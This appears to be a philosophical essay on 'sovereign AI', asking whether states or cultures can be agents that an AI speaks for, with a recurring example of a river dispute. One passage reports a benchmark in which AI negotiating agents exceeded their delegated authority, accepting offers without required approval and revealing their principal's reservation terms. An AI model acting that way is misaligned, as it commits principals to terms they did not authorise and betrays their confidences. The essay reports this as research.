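# Should Nations and Cultures Have AI Systems That Act for Them?

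## What it would mean for a group to have its own AI

A group's own AI is an AI system that belongs to a nation, people or community and acts in its name and manner. Since 2023, presidents, ministers and chip makers have urged countries to get such systems, usually calling them "sovereign AI". Most of the systems governments have built so far are only language models (the software behind chatbots) that handle a national language well. Whether a group should also let an AI deal with outsiders on its behalf depends on what sort of thing the group is, who may speak for it, and what it owes its members and neighbours.

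Suppose a small country lies downstream of a larger neighbour on a shared river. The neighbour proposes to hold back a fifth of the dry-season flow for two years while it fills a reservoir. It offers cheap electricity in return and wants an answer within the month. The small country's foreign minister tells the ministry's AI system to answer "in our way and in our name".

To reply "in our way," an AI has to follow the country's customs as well as write correctly. Suppose the country by custom hears the riverside villages before it replies to anyone about water, never refuses outright in a first letter, and treats an unwritten understanding about the spawning months as binding. An AI that sent a courteous reply within the hour would get the tone right but still break the first custom, because nobody would have heard the villages. There may also be no single way for the AI to follow, since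 people in the capital want the electricity and people in the delta want the water.

"In our name" means that the reply commits the country. If the AI accepts the two years, the neighbour starts pouring concrete, and a government that then disowns the reply will be in a dispute. So someone with the right to bind the country must have authorised the AI to do so, within limits that the neighbour can find out, and someone must be accountable for the result. The AI could have this authority without writing as the country would, just as a foreign law firm can when it writes in the country's name. Writing as the country would also doesn't confer authority, since a novelist from the delta could do that and commit nobody. The minister wants an AI that has the authority and also writes as the country would.

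### Four things a group may want

People who ask for "our own AI" may be asking for different systems. The least demanding is an AI that knows the group's culture. Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025), in *Global AI cultures*, point out that most large language models learn from internet text that is mainly English and Anglo-American, and do worse in other languages. SEA-LION, a model from Singapore, is one attempt to fill this gap. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, note that its promoters say it handles Indonesian languages better than the leading corporate models. In the river case, such an AI would know about the spawning months, but anyone could use that knowledge, including the neighbour's officials when they prepare their offer.

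A group may also want an AI that serves its members in their language and by their norms. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes Bhashini, an Indian translation platform that opens digital services to people who speak the country's many languages. A farmer in the delta could ask such a system what the reservoir would do to her fields and get an answer she can understand. The principal, the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts, would then be the farmer rather than the country as a whole.

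An AI that decides by the group's values is a bigger step. South Korea came to want something close to this after GPT-4, an American model from OpenAI, described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. Yew and colleagues trace Korean efforts to build sovereign language models to this episode. The disagreement was over whose judgment the model should give, so better Korean would not have helped. Still, a system that weighs water against electricity by the country's own priorities only produces a judgment, which the minister can adopt or reject.

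An AI could also act for the group towards outsiders, as the minister's would if it sent the reply. Only an AI that does this fully extends what philosophers call collective agency, a group's capacity to form aims and judgments and to act on them as one. An AI that divides irrigation water among the country's own farmers exercises part of that agency, but the farmers belong to the group whose decision it is and can press the group to decide otherwise. The neighbour has no such standing, and it treats what the AI says as the country's word.

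The four wishes don't have to be met in order. A state could let a foreign-built program trade for its wealth fund, and the program would act for the state without any knowledge of its culture. Most existing projects, though, aim for AI that knows the culture or serves the members. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) surveys national efforts by region, and many of its examples are models built for particular languages: an EU-backed project to cover all European languages by 2028, Falcon Arabic from Abu Dhabi, and a Japanese model meant to catch subtleties that ChatGPT misses. None of these three is meant to respond to a neighbouring group on its own group's behalf.

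### How the wish entered politics

Dale dates the rise of sovereign AI to around 2020, when European policy makers were arguing about digital sovereignty and data protection. Yew and colleagues trace a related claim to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada began to assert rights of ownership, control, access and possession over data, against the federal government.

Vladimir Putin accused Western AI of cultural bias on 24 November 2023 at AI Journey, a yearly conference run by the Russian bank Sber. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI* (2023), an AFP report, he said that some Western search engines and generative models are biased and "sometimes simply ignore and cancel" Russian culture. He added that an AI made to Western standards "could be xenophobic" (AP, in Newsday, 2023). As a remedy, he proposed models rooted in Russia's "traditional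 culture", according to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). Dubow (2023), a commentator in The Moscow Times, thought Russian AI was in a grim state largely because of Putin's own policies. If so, the complaint about cancellation also drew attention away from the domestic causes of Russia's lag in AI.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had a commercial interest in the subject. In the same month, he told an audience in Paris that every country needed to build its sovereign AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). His better-known speech was on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, where he said that countries need their own AI infrastructure to profit from AI and protect their culture. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to BusinessLIVE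 (2024).

Huang's best-known phrase from that day is "it codifies your culture", and "it" is usually taken to mean sovereign AI. Letzing interprets it that way in *What is 'sovereign AI' and why is the concept so appealing*, an article for the World Economic Forum, and the shortened quotation in Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog, can easily be read the same way. Zawya gives a longer quotation: "Your country owns the data; it codifies your culture". In this version, the data hold the culture, and a country makes AI by refining them. Huang then advised leaders to codify their language and cultural data into a model of their own, so the popular reading is not far from his view. The difference still matters, because an archive of the small country's letters records how it has dealt with its neighbours, but a model made from that archive may not deal with them in the same way.

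Huang had a commercial interest in sovereign AI because Nvidia sells AI chips. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI accounts for about $30 billion, or 14%, of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has since replaced "sovereign AI" in the blog post with "AI adapted for each country".

Governments took up the idea for their own reasons. The Emirati minister on stage with Huang said his country completely subscribed to the vision. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, Emmanuel Macron called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative for France. Several governments emphasized values. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* reports that authoritarian governments now argue that their societies should not have to accept the Western values in AI systems.

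Putin returned to the theme at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, calling for more digitised Russian data to train domestic models. He said that this concerned "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values", according to the English summary in *IN BRIEF* from TASS, the state news agency. He also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. In 2023 he had complained that foreign models leave Russia out. His new complaint, that they influence how Russians think, gives the state a reason to control domestic models as well as build them. But *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, a report by the Czech public television channel ČT24, says that even leading Russian assistants learn from Western and Chinese models. China has its own rule that AI output must keep to "core socialist values".

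"Sovereign AI" has so many meanings that Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) compared defining it to nailing jelly to a wall. Chile and Taiwan fund home-grown open models to gain cultural autonomy, France and Brazil are building their capacity to regulate, and Britain has committed £500 million to a unit for growth and national security. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *Sovereign AI* divides it into data, compute (chips and data centres), models and norms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Dale also considers a strict definition, which requires a country to have every layer at home, and finds that arguably only China meets it.

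All these definitions are about control, and none requires the AI to speak for anybody. Letzing gives Denmark's AI supercomputer as an example of sovereign AI, and its first projects included better weather forecasts, which don't express a national style or commit anyone to anything. An AI can also speak for a group that has very little control over it. For example, a village council could authorise an AI on rented machines to answer letters in the village's name.

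Yew and colleagues borrow four senses of sovereignty from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. The Korean reaction to GPT-4 concerns the exclusion of outside powers. In the river letter example, the minister's AI also needs recognition, because the neighbour has to accept its reply as the country's, and a country cannot build that acceptance at home.

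### How a language model gets its behaviour

Huang and Putin both assume that a model can take on a culture or a set of values. This can happen at several stages. Developers first train a base model, a very large network of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. What the model first learns about the small country comes from this collection, as much from foreign newspapers as from the country's own. Letzing wrote in 2024 that training a large model might soon cost more than $1 billion, so few small countries will take this step alone. The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use sample conversations and ratings of replies to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a certain tone. The ministry could fine-tune a model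 on forty years of its own letters. Some developers also write a model constitution, a statement of the values and rules the model should follow, and use it to produce and grade training examples. The ministry's might include the rule that no reply about water goes out before the villages have spoken. The last stage is instructions at use, text that an operator gives the model along with the request, such as "accept no more than one dry season". These instructions cost almost nothing and do not change the model itself.

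When a government announces that it has put its values into an AI, it matters whether those values are in the model's instructions or in its training. A foreign model with a page of instructions and a model trained from scratch at home might give the same answer to the neighbour's letter this month. They might well answer the next letter differently if it raises a matter the instructions don't cover.

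A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Engineers make it an AI agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of the output as commands, such as looking up the flow records or sending a message. The program carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step, until the task is done or the program stops it. Putin gave a fair description of such systems in a 2026 speech. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) reports him saying that they plan their work, call on other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. He also wanted a list of actions that AI may not take without a human. Permission to send letters matters a good deal for the ministry, because an AI that has it is dealing with the neighbour, not just helping an official with drafts. Even then it is an agent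 only in the engineer's sense. In the older legal and political sense, an agent acts for a principal who has authorised it, and an AI does not gain that authorisation by being good at planning.

### The case in seven premises

The case for giving a group its own AI, one that acts for it towards outsiders, goes like this:

1. The group is an agent: it can form aims and judgments and act on them as one.
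2. An AI can extend the group's agency, so that what the AI does is still the group's doing.
3. The group has a way of acting that an AI can carry.
4. Someone has the authority to define that way of acting.
5. The AI does not wrong the group's own members.
6. The group must own the AI, and can, because an AI in other hands would not reliably be the group's.
7. The AI does not make outsiders worse off.

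Therefore the group should have its own AI.

Strictly, the premises support only the slightly weaker conclusion that the group could have such an AI and nobody would have a serious complaint. A country whose diplomats already answer letters competently might accept all seven premises and still prefer to spend the money on wells. But people who oppose these systems rarely object only to the cost, and nearly all their objections dispute one of the premises.

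Either premise can fail while the other holds. HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, is developing Arabic models for regional and global markets, and an AI might learn a good deal of what its Arabic-speaking users share. But no body forms judgments for all Arabic speakers, so the premise about agency fails for them even if the one about a way of acting holds. The river country has a government and can act, so it meets the premise about agency, but the capital and the delta may share no way of acting for a model to learn. Natale and colleagues follow the critic Raymond Williams in insisting on "cultures" in the plural, because social and economic groups within a nation have cultures of their own.

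Authority is a separate matter. Just after a bitterly divided American election, Letzing wrote, "To codify your culture, you might have to first agree on what it is." A country could also settle the question by a procedure that the losers accept, and the premise about authority would then hold without agreement. Even so, if the ministry, acting within its powers, excludes the villages from "our way", its AI may represent the country faithfully and still wrong the people on the riverbank.

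The premise about outsiders can fail even when the AI does exactly what its owners want. Letzing imagines a security system trained on local values that flags behaviour that departs from them as a threat. The more closely such a system followed those values, the worse it would be for a foreigner passing through.

The ownership premise is different because it can fail in two ways. If a group can get a faithful agent without owning it, the minister may rent one. If ownership is necessary but out of a small country's reach, the case fails for that country. Companies also offer to help with ownership. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others sell chips, clouds and models under the sovereign label, but Meinhardt and colleagues find that these products often change the form of a country's dependence on the seller without ending it. Even a product that ended it would not support the other premises,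 since no supplier can sell the capital and the delta an agreement about the river, or give a scattered people a body that decides for it. The premises are not fully independent, however. If a group is not an agent at all, the AI has no agency to extend, so the second premise fails along with the first.

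## Whether a nation or a culture can act as one agent

Newspapers report that a country wants electricity, trusts a forecast or has broken its word, and readers rarely ask how a country could do such things. To say that a group is an agent is to take such statements literally. This is easy to accept for the small country on the river, harder for the people of the delta, who share a dialect and a way of fishing, and harder still for everyone who speaks the country's language, wherever they live.

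### What a group needs to be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of how groups can be agents in *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have beliefs (or other states that represent how things are), desires (or other states that motivate it), and a capacity to process both and act on them. A company, a church or a government can meet these conditions, because they concern what a thing does and don't require a brain or consciousness. List considers such groups to be literally agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports his view that social scientists could not make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents with goals.

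In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that an agent must have a goal and keep pursuing it when circumstances change. He therefore denies that a sunflower is an agent, even though it reliably turns to face the sun. He contrasts it with a simple robot that stands fallen bottles upright and adjusts to the size, shape and position of each one.

Many groups fail this test. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in trouble in the water. They act together on purpose, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A club or a church has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and it can keep revising its aims and beliefs as its members come and go. In the river country, the neighbours who filled sandbags one night are like the people on the beach, and the irrigation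 board is like the club.

Pettit also says that people have to go along with a group knowingly, whereas ants keep a colony going without any choice in the matter. People may do so reluctantly, like a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. They go along with a voice that they treat as the group's own, such as a spokesperson or a voting procedure. When this voice declares that the group intends something, the declaration makes it true, provided the members acquiesce, so the voice cannot be wrong in the way that someone reporting on the group's intentions can.

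This power lets a group make commitments. A person who fails to do what she said she intended can plead that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A group that speaks through an authorised voice cannot plead that it misread its own mind, and by making a pledge it can give up the excuse that it changed its mind. The essay *How to tell if a group is an agent* treats a group's dealings with others, mainly its contracts and commitments, as the practical evidence that it is an agent. So one way to test a group is to send it an offer. The river country can reply, and its reply will still hold after the next election, but nobody could say where to send an offer to the delta's way of life.

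### How three consistent people make an inconsistent group

Suppose the neighbour begins to fill its reservoir early, and the country's river council has to decide whether to impose sanctions. Its three members, a lawyer, an engineer and a fisherman, agree to vote on whether the neighbour broke the treaty, whether a broken treaty warrants sanctions, and then whether to impose them.

| | The neighbour broke the treaty | A broken treaty warrants sanctions | We should impose sanctions |
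|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Fisherman | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the council decides each question by majority vote, it concludes that the neighbour broke the treaty and that a broken treaty warrants sanctions, yet refuses to impose them. This inconsistency is known as the discursive dilemma. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives an example of the same form about a budget deficit and health spending, and traces the modern discussion to work on courts with several judges.

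Suppose two contractors offer to build the council an AI. One asks the members about the facts and the principles, writes the majority's answers into a constitution, and has a model reason from it. This AI imposes sanctions. The other contractor fine-tunes a model on the council's verdicts, and that AI leaves the neighbour alone. Both contractors can truthfully tell the minister that their system follows the majority. More data about the members would not help to choose between the two systems, because the table already contains everything the members think on the matter.

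An AI that reasons from the claims most of a group accepts could even do something that every member opposes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so a system that reasoned from the majority's views would take away everyone's pay rise.

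A cleverer voting rule will not get rid of the problem. List and Pettit proved that for many sets of connected questions, including the council's, no rule can satisfy four conditions at once:

- It accepts any combination of views, so long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.
- It gives every member equal weight.
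- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and by the same standard for every question.

A council that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give something up. If the lawyer decides everything, the members are no longer equal. If the council acts only on unanimous judgments, it stays consistent but reaches no judgment in the treaty case. If it votes on the premises and deduces the rest, it ignores what the members think about sanctions. The only other option is for members to have opinions so alike that the conflict never arises. People who speak of "our values" may be assuming this kind of agreement, which a country divided between the capital and the delta can't count on.

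Pettit's own remedy is a straw vote. Members vote on each question and check the result against their earlier votes. If they find a clash, they identify the smallest set of votes that produces it and discuss which one to reverse. The council might decide that the treaty was not really broken, that a first breach deserves only a protest, or that it must impose sanctions after all. Whichever it chooses, it will adopt at least one judgment that most of its members had voted against. Pettit concludes that such a group has to make up its own mind, and that nobody can work out its judgments by looking at its members' opinions on each question separately.

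If he is right, surveying a group cannot in principle produce an AI that acts for it, however large the survey. Building the AI from an archive has the same problem. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Forty years of a ministry's letters will contain many promises that conflict in this way. An AI could find the conflicts faster than any committee, but the archive will often not show which promise the ministry would rather have kept.

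### Hobbes, Gilbert and the people who deny that groups act

Thomas Hobbes had a simpler account. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that a multitude becomes one person only when it has a single representative. The representative supplies the unity, so the multitude doesn't need a common mind first. According to Pettit, Hobbes applied this to a company of merchants as well as to a commonwealth, and he allowed the representative to be either one man or a majority of the members. The discursive dilemma is a problem for the majority version, because a majority can contradict itself. If the representative is one man, there may be no group agent at all, only an individual whose orders everybody carries out.

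Margaret Gilbert, a contemporary philosopher, starts from the members instead. On her view, as Fourie summarises it, people who enter a joint commitment form a "plural subject" distinct from each of them. For example, if two people agree to walk to the coast together and one turns back halfway without a word, the other has a complaint that a stranger on the same road would not have. The commitment belongs to both of them, so neither can cancel it alone.

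H. D. Lewis thought that talk of a nation or culture acting as one agent was at best shorthand. He wrote shortly after the Second World War, when commentators were arguing over whether the German people as a whole bore responsibility for the atrocities. Fourie reports that Lewis held his position on moral grounds, believing that respect for the dignity of individuals requires us to accept that only they act and only they answer for what they do. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a company's actions always begin with its members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as if" sense.

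*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) challenges List and Pettit's view that group agents are real. Moen has also argued that List and Pettit underrate the strategic behaviour of members, and that treating a group as an agent therefore does not help us predict what it will do. In the river council, for example, if the decision is deduced from the votes on the premises, the engineer can stop the sanctions by voting that the neighbour kept the treaty, even though he believes it did not. Only the lawyer would then vote that there had been a breach. The engineer's tactics would thus determine the council's official belief about the treaty, and an AI built on that belief would carry their effect into the next dispute.

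Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects the claims that group agency is a metaphor, a front for particular individuals, or an idea that social theory could do without. The straw vote gives him some support, since the council's final decision may not match the majority view on every point. But it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because the lawyer, the engineer and the fisherman did all the voting and revising. If the sanctions starve somebody, anyone asking who is to blame will want their names. One can accept List and Pettit's account of how states behave and still share Lewis's worry that people will use it to avoid blame.

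### A state, a tribe, a diaspora and a language

A state meets the conditions of most of these accounts. It has offices that gather information, a budget that ranks its aims, and treaties that outlast the people who signed them. It also has the representative that Hobbes requires. Gilbert's account fits less easily, because most citizens were born into their state and have never knowingly entered a commitment with millions of strangers. Pettit requires less of citizens. Someone who pays her taxes only to avoid prison still goes along with the state in the sense he requires.

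A tribe with a council may be a clearer case of a single agent than a large state. If the council listens to the families, makes decisions and keeps to them, and the members act on those decisions, the tribe meets List and Pettit's conditions, and Hobbes could count the council as its representative. In a tribe of eight hundred people, most adults could also meet and commit themselves to one another, much as Gilbert's walkers do. The tribe doesn't need to be wealthy or recognised by a court as a legal person for any of this.

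Most diasporas are not agents. Emigrants from the delta who live in a dozen foreign cities may all send money home after a flood, and in doing so they resemble the people on Pettit's beach. But they have no way to decide as a group what to do about the reservoir. Their associations can be agents, and one may claim to speak for all the emigrants, but those who have never heard of it have not accepted it as their representative. On Hobbes's view, the emigrants could become one person only by appointing a representative.

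The speakers of a language are even less like an agent. An academy that rules on spelling can have aims and carry them out, but the millions of speakers who ignore its rulings are not its members. Even if all the speakers had jointly committed, in Gilbert's sense, to using words in certain ways, they would not have committed to anything about dams.

On Lewis's view, none of the four groups acts, and an AI that speaks for any of them really acts for particular people, whom we ought to identify. This weakens the case for a state's own AI less than one might expect. Velasquez allows that people can decide to treat an entity as if it had intentions, as the law commonly does. The neighbour can likewise treat the river country as if it had made a promise, and hold its officials to it. Nobody treats the speakers of a language this way. So the premise about agency, or a workable substitute for it,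 holds for states on nearly every account but fails for most cultures on all of them.

"Nation" can mean a state or a people. Fourie counts the legal agency of states as conventional and the moral agency of nations and peoples as contested. Much of the talk about sovereign AI mixes the two meanings. For example, Jensen Huang told governments that a country's data codify its culture, but a culture, unlike a government, usually can't sign a contract.

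### If a state is already a machine

Someone might object that this division makes too much of human institutions. A state is artificial too, so why should it matter whether a culture gets its power to act from a ministry or from an AI? Runciman (2023) makes this comparison most fully in *The Handover*. He describes states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people built for their own convenience and may fail to control. In his account, they also made AI possible, and he suggests that all three may have more in common with one another than with us.

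Runciman starts with the opening of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes calls the state an "artificial man" and compares it with a watch. Runciman then considers several modern versions of the idea. The state isn't really a robot, because nobody can touch it, but it resembles an algorithm, a procedure for turning information into results. The historian George Dyson went further and read Hobbes's state as a kind of distributed brain. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own and thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. The state does, however, have the power to act on a scale that no individual can match.

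Runciman also notes that "person" comes from a word for a mask. A masked actor wants the audience to believe that the mask is speaking, and the mask and actor together have a presence that neither has alone. The comparison fits an AI that speaks for a people rather well, but it also raises the question of who is speaking through the AI.

In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*, Donohoe, then an Irish government minister, objected that states and corporations have no life of their own and do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. Runciman had partly anticipated this objection: he describes the state as a machine built from living people who join in willingly, and he admits that states have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up. This reliance on people matters more for a cultural AI than for Runciman's history, because the people who make up a state can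 strike, resign or vote the other way, while the numbers inside a language model can neither consent nor refuse. Comparing states with AI shows that an artificial thing can be an agent, as List and Pettit's conditions already allowed, but gives no reason to think that an AI named after a culture has that culture's backing.

*Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop in Oxford, addressed whether AI systems could themselves be members of group agents. This is a real possibility for a state or a company, because the group already exists and an AI could join it. A culture without an organisation of its own has no such group for an AI to join.

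### An AI that creates the agent it claims to extend

Suppose a foundation in the capital collects the delta's songs, court records and fishing customs, trains an AI on them and puts it online as the Voice of the Delta. The villages have headmen, but nobody decides for the delta as a whole. The neighbour's engineers ask the AI whether the delta would accept the reservoir. It replies that the delta would, if the river keeps its full flow in the spawning months.

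The delta has no collective judgment for this reply to express. The AI may have estimated the villagers' opinions well, but the treaty vote showed that one can know every member's opinion and still not know what the group thinks. For now, the reply is the foundation's act, although it is presented as the delta's.

Suppose that it works. The neighbour keeps the flow up in the spawning months. Villagers begin to send the Voice their complaints, headmen quote it in quarrels, and journalists ask it what the delta wants. After ten years, people who act for the delta follow the Voice's directions and expect others to do the same. On Pettit's account, the AI has now created the agent it claimed to extend, because the delta has something close to an authorised voice and, through it, aims, beliefs and promises that it did not have before.

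This reverses the case in seven premises, where the group's agency was meant to be a reason for giving it an AI. Here the group becomes an agent only because the AI has been running for ten years. The villagers also lose a way of complaining. In the first year a fisherman could object that the Voice had no right to announce what the delta thinks, since the delta had decided nothing. Once the Voice's statements settle what the delta thinks, he can no longer object that they misstate the delta's position, only that the position is foolish or unfair.

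Defenders of such an AI can reasonably reply that parliaments and churches also helped to form the peoples they represent. Settlers from Norway and the British Isles set up the Althing, Iceland's assembly, around 930, and became one political community largely by bringing their disputes to it. The Armenian Church held a scattered people together through centuries without an Armenian state. If Hobbes is right that a multitude becomes one person only when something represents it, these peoples could hardly have become agents before they were represented. Requiring a people to be an agent before anyone may speak for it would rule out most of the institutions that now speak for peoples.

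So any objection must be to how an AI would create an agent, not to its creating one at all. A puzzle about Pettit's theory helps here. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks how individuals can start reasoning as one, which is supposed to make them an agent, unless they are an agent already. Pettit's beach example suggests an answer. The people in the human chain act together without being a group agent, and people can found an assembly in the same way, by a single joint action that leaves a lasting procedure behind. The Icelandic settlers could do that, but the foundation in the capital can't do it for the delta, because the people whose joint action it is must take part in it.

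A parliament also depends on its people in a way that the Voice doesn't. Members have to turn up, and somebody has to collect the taxes they vote for, so a parliament that everyone ignores soon stops being one. The Voice would go on answering letters even if every villager ignored it. Outsiders might then treat its answers as the delta's word although nobody in the delta had gone along with them, and a neighbour who wanted quick agreement would have good reason to do so. The contrast is less clear in history, because states have forced languages on schoolchildren and churches have forced creeds on villages, and by Pettit's standard even grudging acquiescence is enough to make a group agent. But that history of force is a reason to want more than Pettit's minimum when somebody proposes to found a new agent, since the delta can still choose how it becomes one.

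The headmen could make the delta an agent themselves by meeting and agreeing to vote on matters that concern the whole river. They could use the AI to draft their letters and point out where a new vote conflicts with an earlier one, but they would decide which vote to give up. One could test which kind of arrangement a people has by switching off the AI for a month and sending them a letter. If the villages can still answer it, or know how to go about answering it, they are a group that an AI can serve.

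## When an AI extends a group's agency and when it replaces it

The river country could act before anyone offered it an AI, so unlike the delta, it doesn't face the problem of an AI creating the group it speaks for. But it may stop deciding things for itself. The ministry's AI might answer letters so well that officials no longer work out what the country thinks before a reply goes out. The replies would still carry the country's name, but the second premise of the case, that what the AI does is still the group's doing, would be false.

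### From translator to trustee

The ministry could give its AI four different jobs. If an official writes the reply and the AI translates it, the AI is a tool, and the official is clearly the author. If officials rely on the AI instead of their own memory for the river's history, such as what the country promised twenty years ago, it is closer to an extension of the ministry. It sends nothing, but they would find it hard to think without it. If the AI may send letters and has orders to "accept one dry season, refuse two, and ask me about anything else", it is a delegate. If the minister says only "get us the best settlement you can", it is a trustee and must judge what is good for the country.

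Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He went on to support freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of the city's merchants. But his voters could hear his reasons and vote him out, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when it was clear that he would lose.

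Instructions never cover everything, so a delegate often has to act like a trustee. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. In the river talks, the neighbour might offer to dig wells in the delta instead of selling cheap electricity. The minister told the AI to ask her about anything else, but that only helps if the AI recognises that her instructions don't cover the wells and stops to ask.

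Current models often don't stop at the limits they are given. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models that anyone can download on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which covers refunds, rents and second-hand sales rather than negotiations between nations. Each model bargains for a simulated person who lets it accept good offers alone, requires it to get approval for middling ones and forbids it to accept anything worse. In a negotiation over a river, an AI might similarly be free to accept the loss of a tenth of the flow, have to ask before accepting the loss of a fifth, and be forbidden to accept the loss of a third. Depending on the model, between 6% and 75% of scenarios ended in the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of duty, such as accepting an offer without the required approval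 or revealing the worst terms the person would take.

The task was feasible, since a fixed-rule program that Liu wrote knowing how the benchmark worked succeeded in 92% of the scenarios. Better delegates probably exist, because Liu switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning and left out the leading commercial systems. Still, a minister who checked only whether the AI had reached an agreement would miss these breaches.

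### Otto's notebook and the ministry's archive

Calling an AI an extension of the ministry should mean more than that officials find it useful. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the idea a stricter meaning in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes things down in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and goes there. Inga, whose memory is fine, does the same by recalling the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

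They did not want every telephone directory to count as part of somebody's mind, so they picked out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- The information is there because he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past.

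The ministry's AI could be in constant use and easy to consult within months, but automatic acceptance is more of a problem. If officials check every answer against the treaties, the AI is only a reference work. If they accept its answers as Otto accepts his notebook, it comes closer to being part of the ministry's memory, but nobody will catch its mistakes. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a language model can produce sentences that nobody wrote, some of them false.

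Clark and Chalmers were not sure that past endorsement was necessary for stored information to count as a person's belief, but it is nearly essential for a group's AI. When the AI finds the promise from twenty years ago, it retrieves something the country adopted by its own procedure. If it states the country's view of the neighbour's wells, it has nothing to retrieve, because the country has never considered them, yet this answer may look just as official as the first.

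A defender of the AI could answer that minds form new judgments all the time through processes that nobody endorsed. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. The defender could add that if three junior lawyers in the ministry had worked out a view on the wells, we would treat their work as part of the country's thinking, so we should treat the AI's work the same way.

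A paper drafted by a country's lawyers becomes the country's view only when someone with the authority to adopt it does so, and that person can also send it back. An AI that drafts the paper instead extends the country's thinking if its work goes through the same review. If its drafts go out without that review, or the minister signs them without reading them, the AI has replaced the part of the process in which the country decides its view.

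### What the country would have done in person

Delegates and trustees act while the principal is away, so a test for them has to compare what they do with what the principal would have done. Jarrett and colleagues proposed one in 2025 under the name "digital representation". As Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, summarise it, the agent must reach the same collective outcome that the person it represents would have reached. Write M for the procedure that turns everybody's contributions into a decision, p for what the principal would have contributed, r for what the AI contributes in her place, and o for what the others contribute. The AI represents her faithfully if

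M(r, o) = M(p, o)

When an AI stands in for a member of a group, the group must reach the decision it would have reached with her in the room. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to stand in for people seeking a consensus, and found the approach feasible.

The test concerns outcomes, so the AI need not use the principal's words. It also measures faithfulness rather than success. If the minister would have conceded two dry seasons and the AI concedes only one, the AI fails the test, even if the ministry is pleased. The test is easy to pass when the principal has no influence. If six other countries on a river commission would have outvoted the river country whatever its envoy said, an AI that said nothing at the meeting would still count as representing it perfectly.

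When the principal is a group, it is hard to say what p is. Unlike a person, a country always has to send someone to the meeting. The foreign minister might trade water for electricity where the water minister would refuse, so the outcome "in person" depends on who would have gone. The envoy would also have called home, and the cabinet's answer might have depended on whether it had heard from the villages that week. If the river council's votes conflict, as they did over sanctions, the council has to choose which one to reverse, and until it does, there may be no fact about what it would have decided.

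The obvious fix is to replace "in person" with "by its usual procedure". The AI then represents the country if it gets the outcome an envoy would have got with instructions the cabinet gave after the villages had spoken. The ministry could test this by having the AI produce its own answers for a year, without sending them, while the cabinet decided every river question as before.

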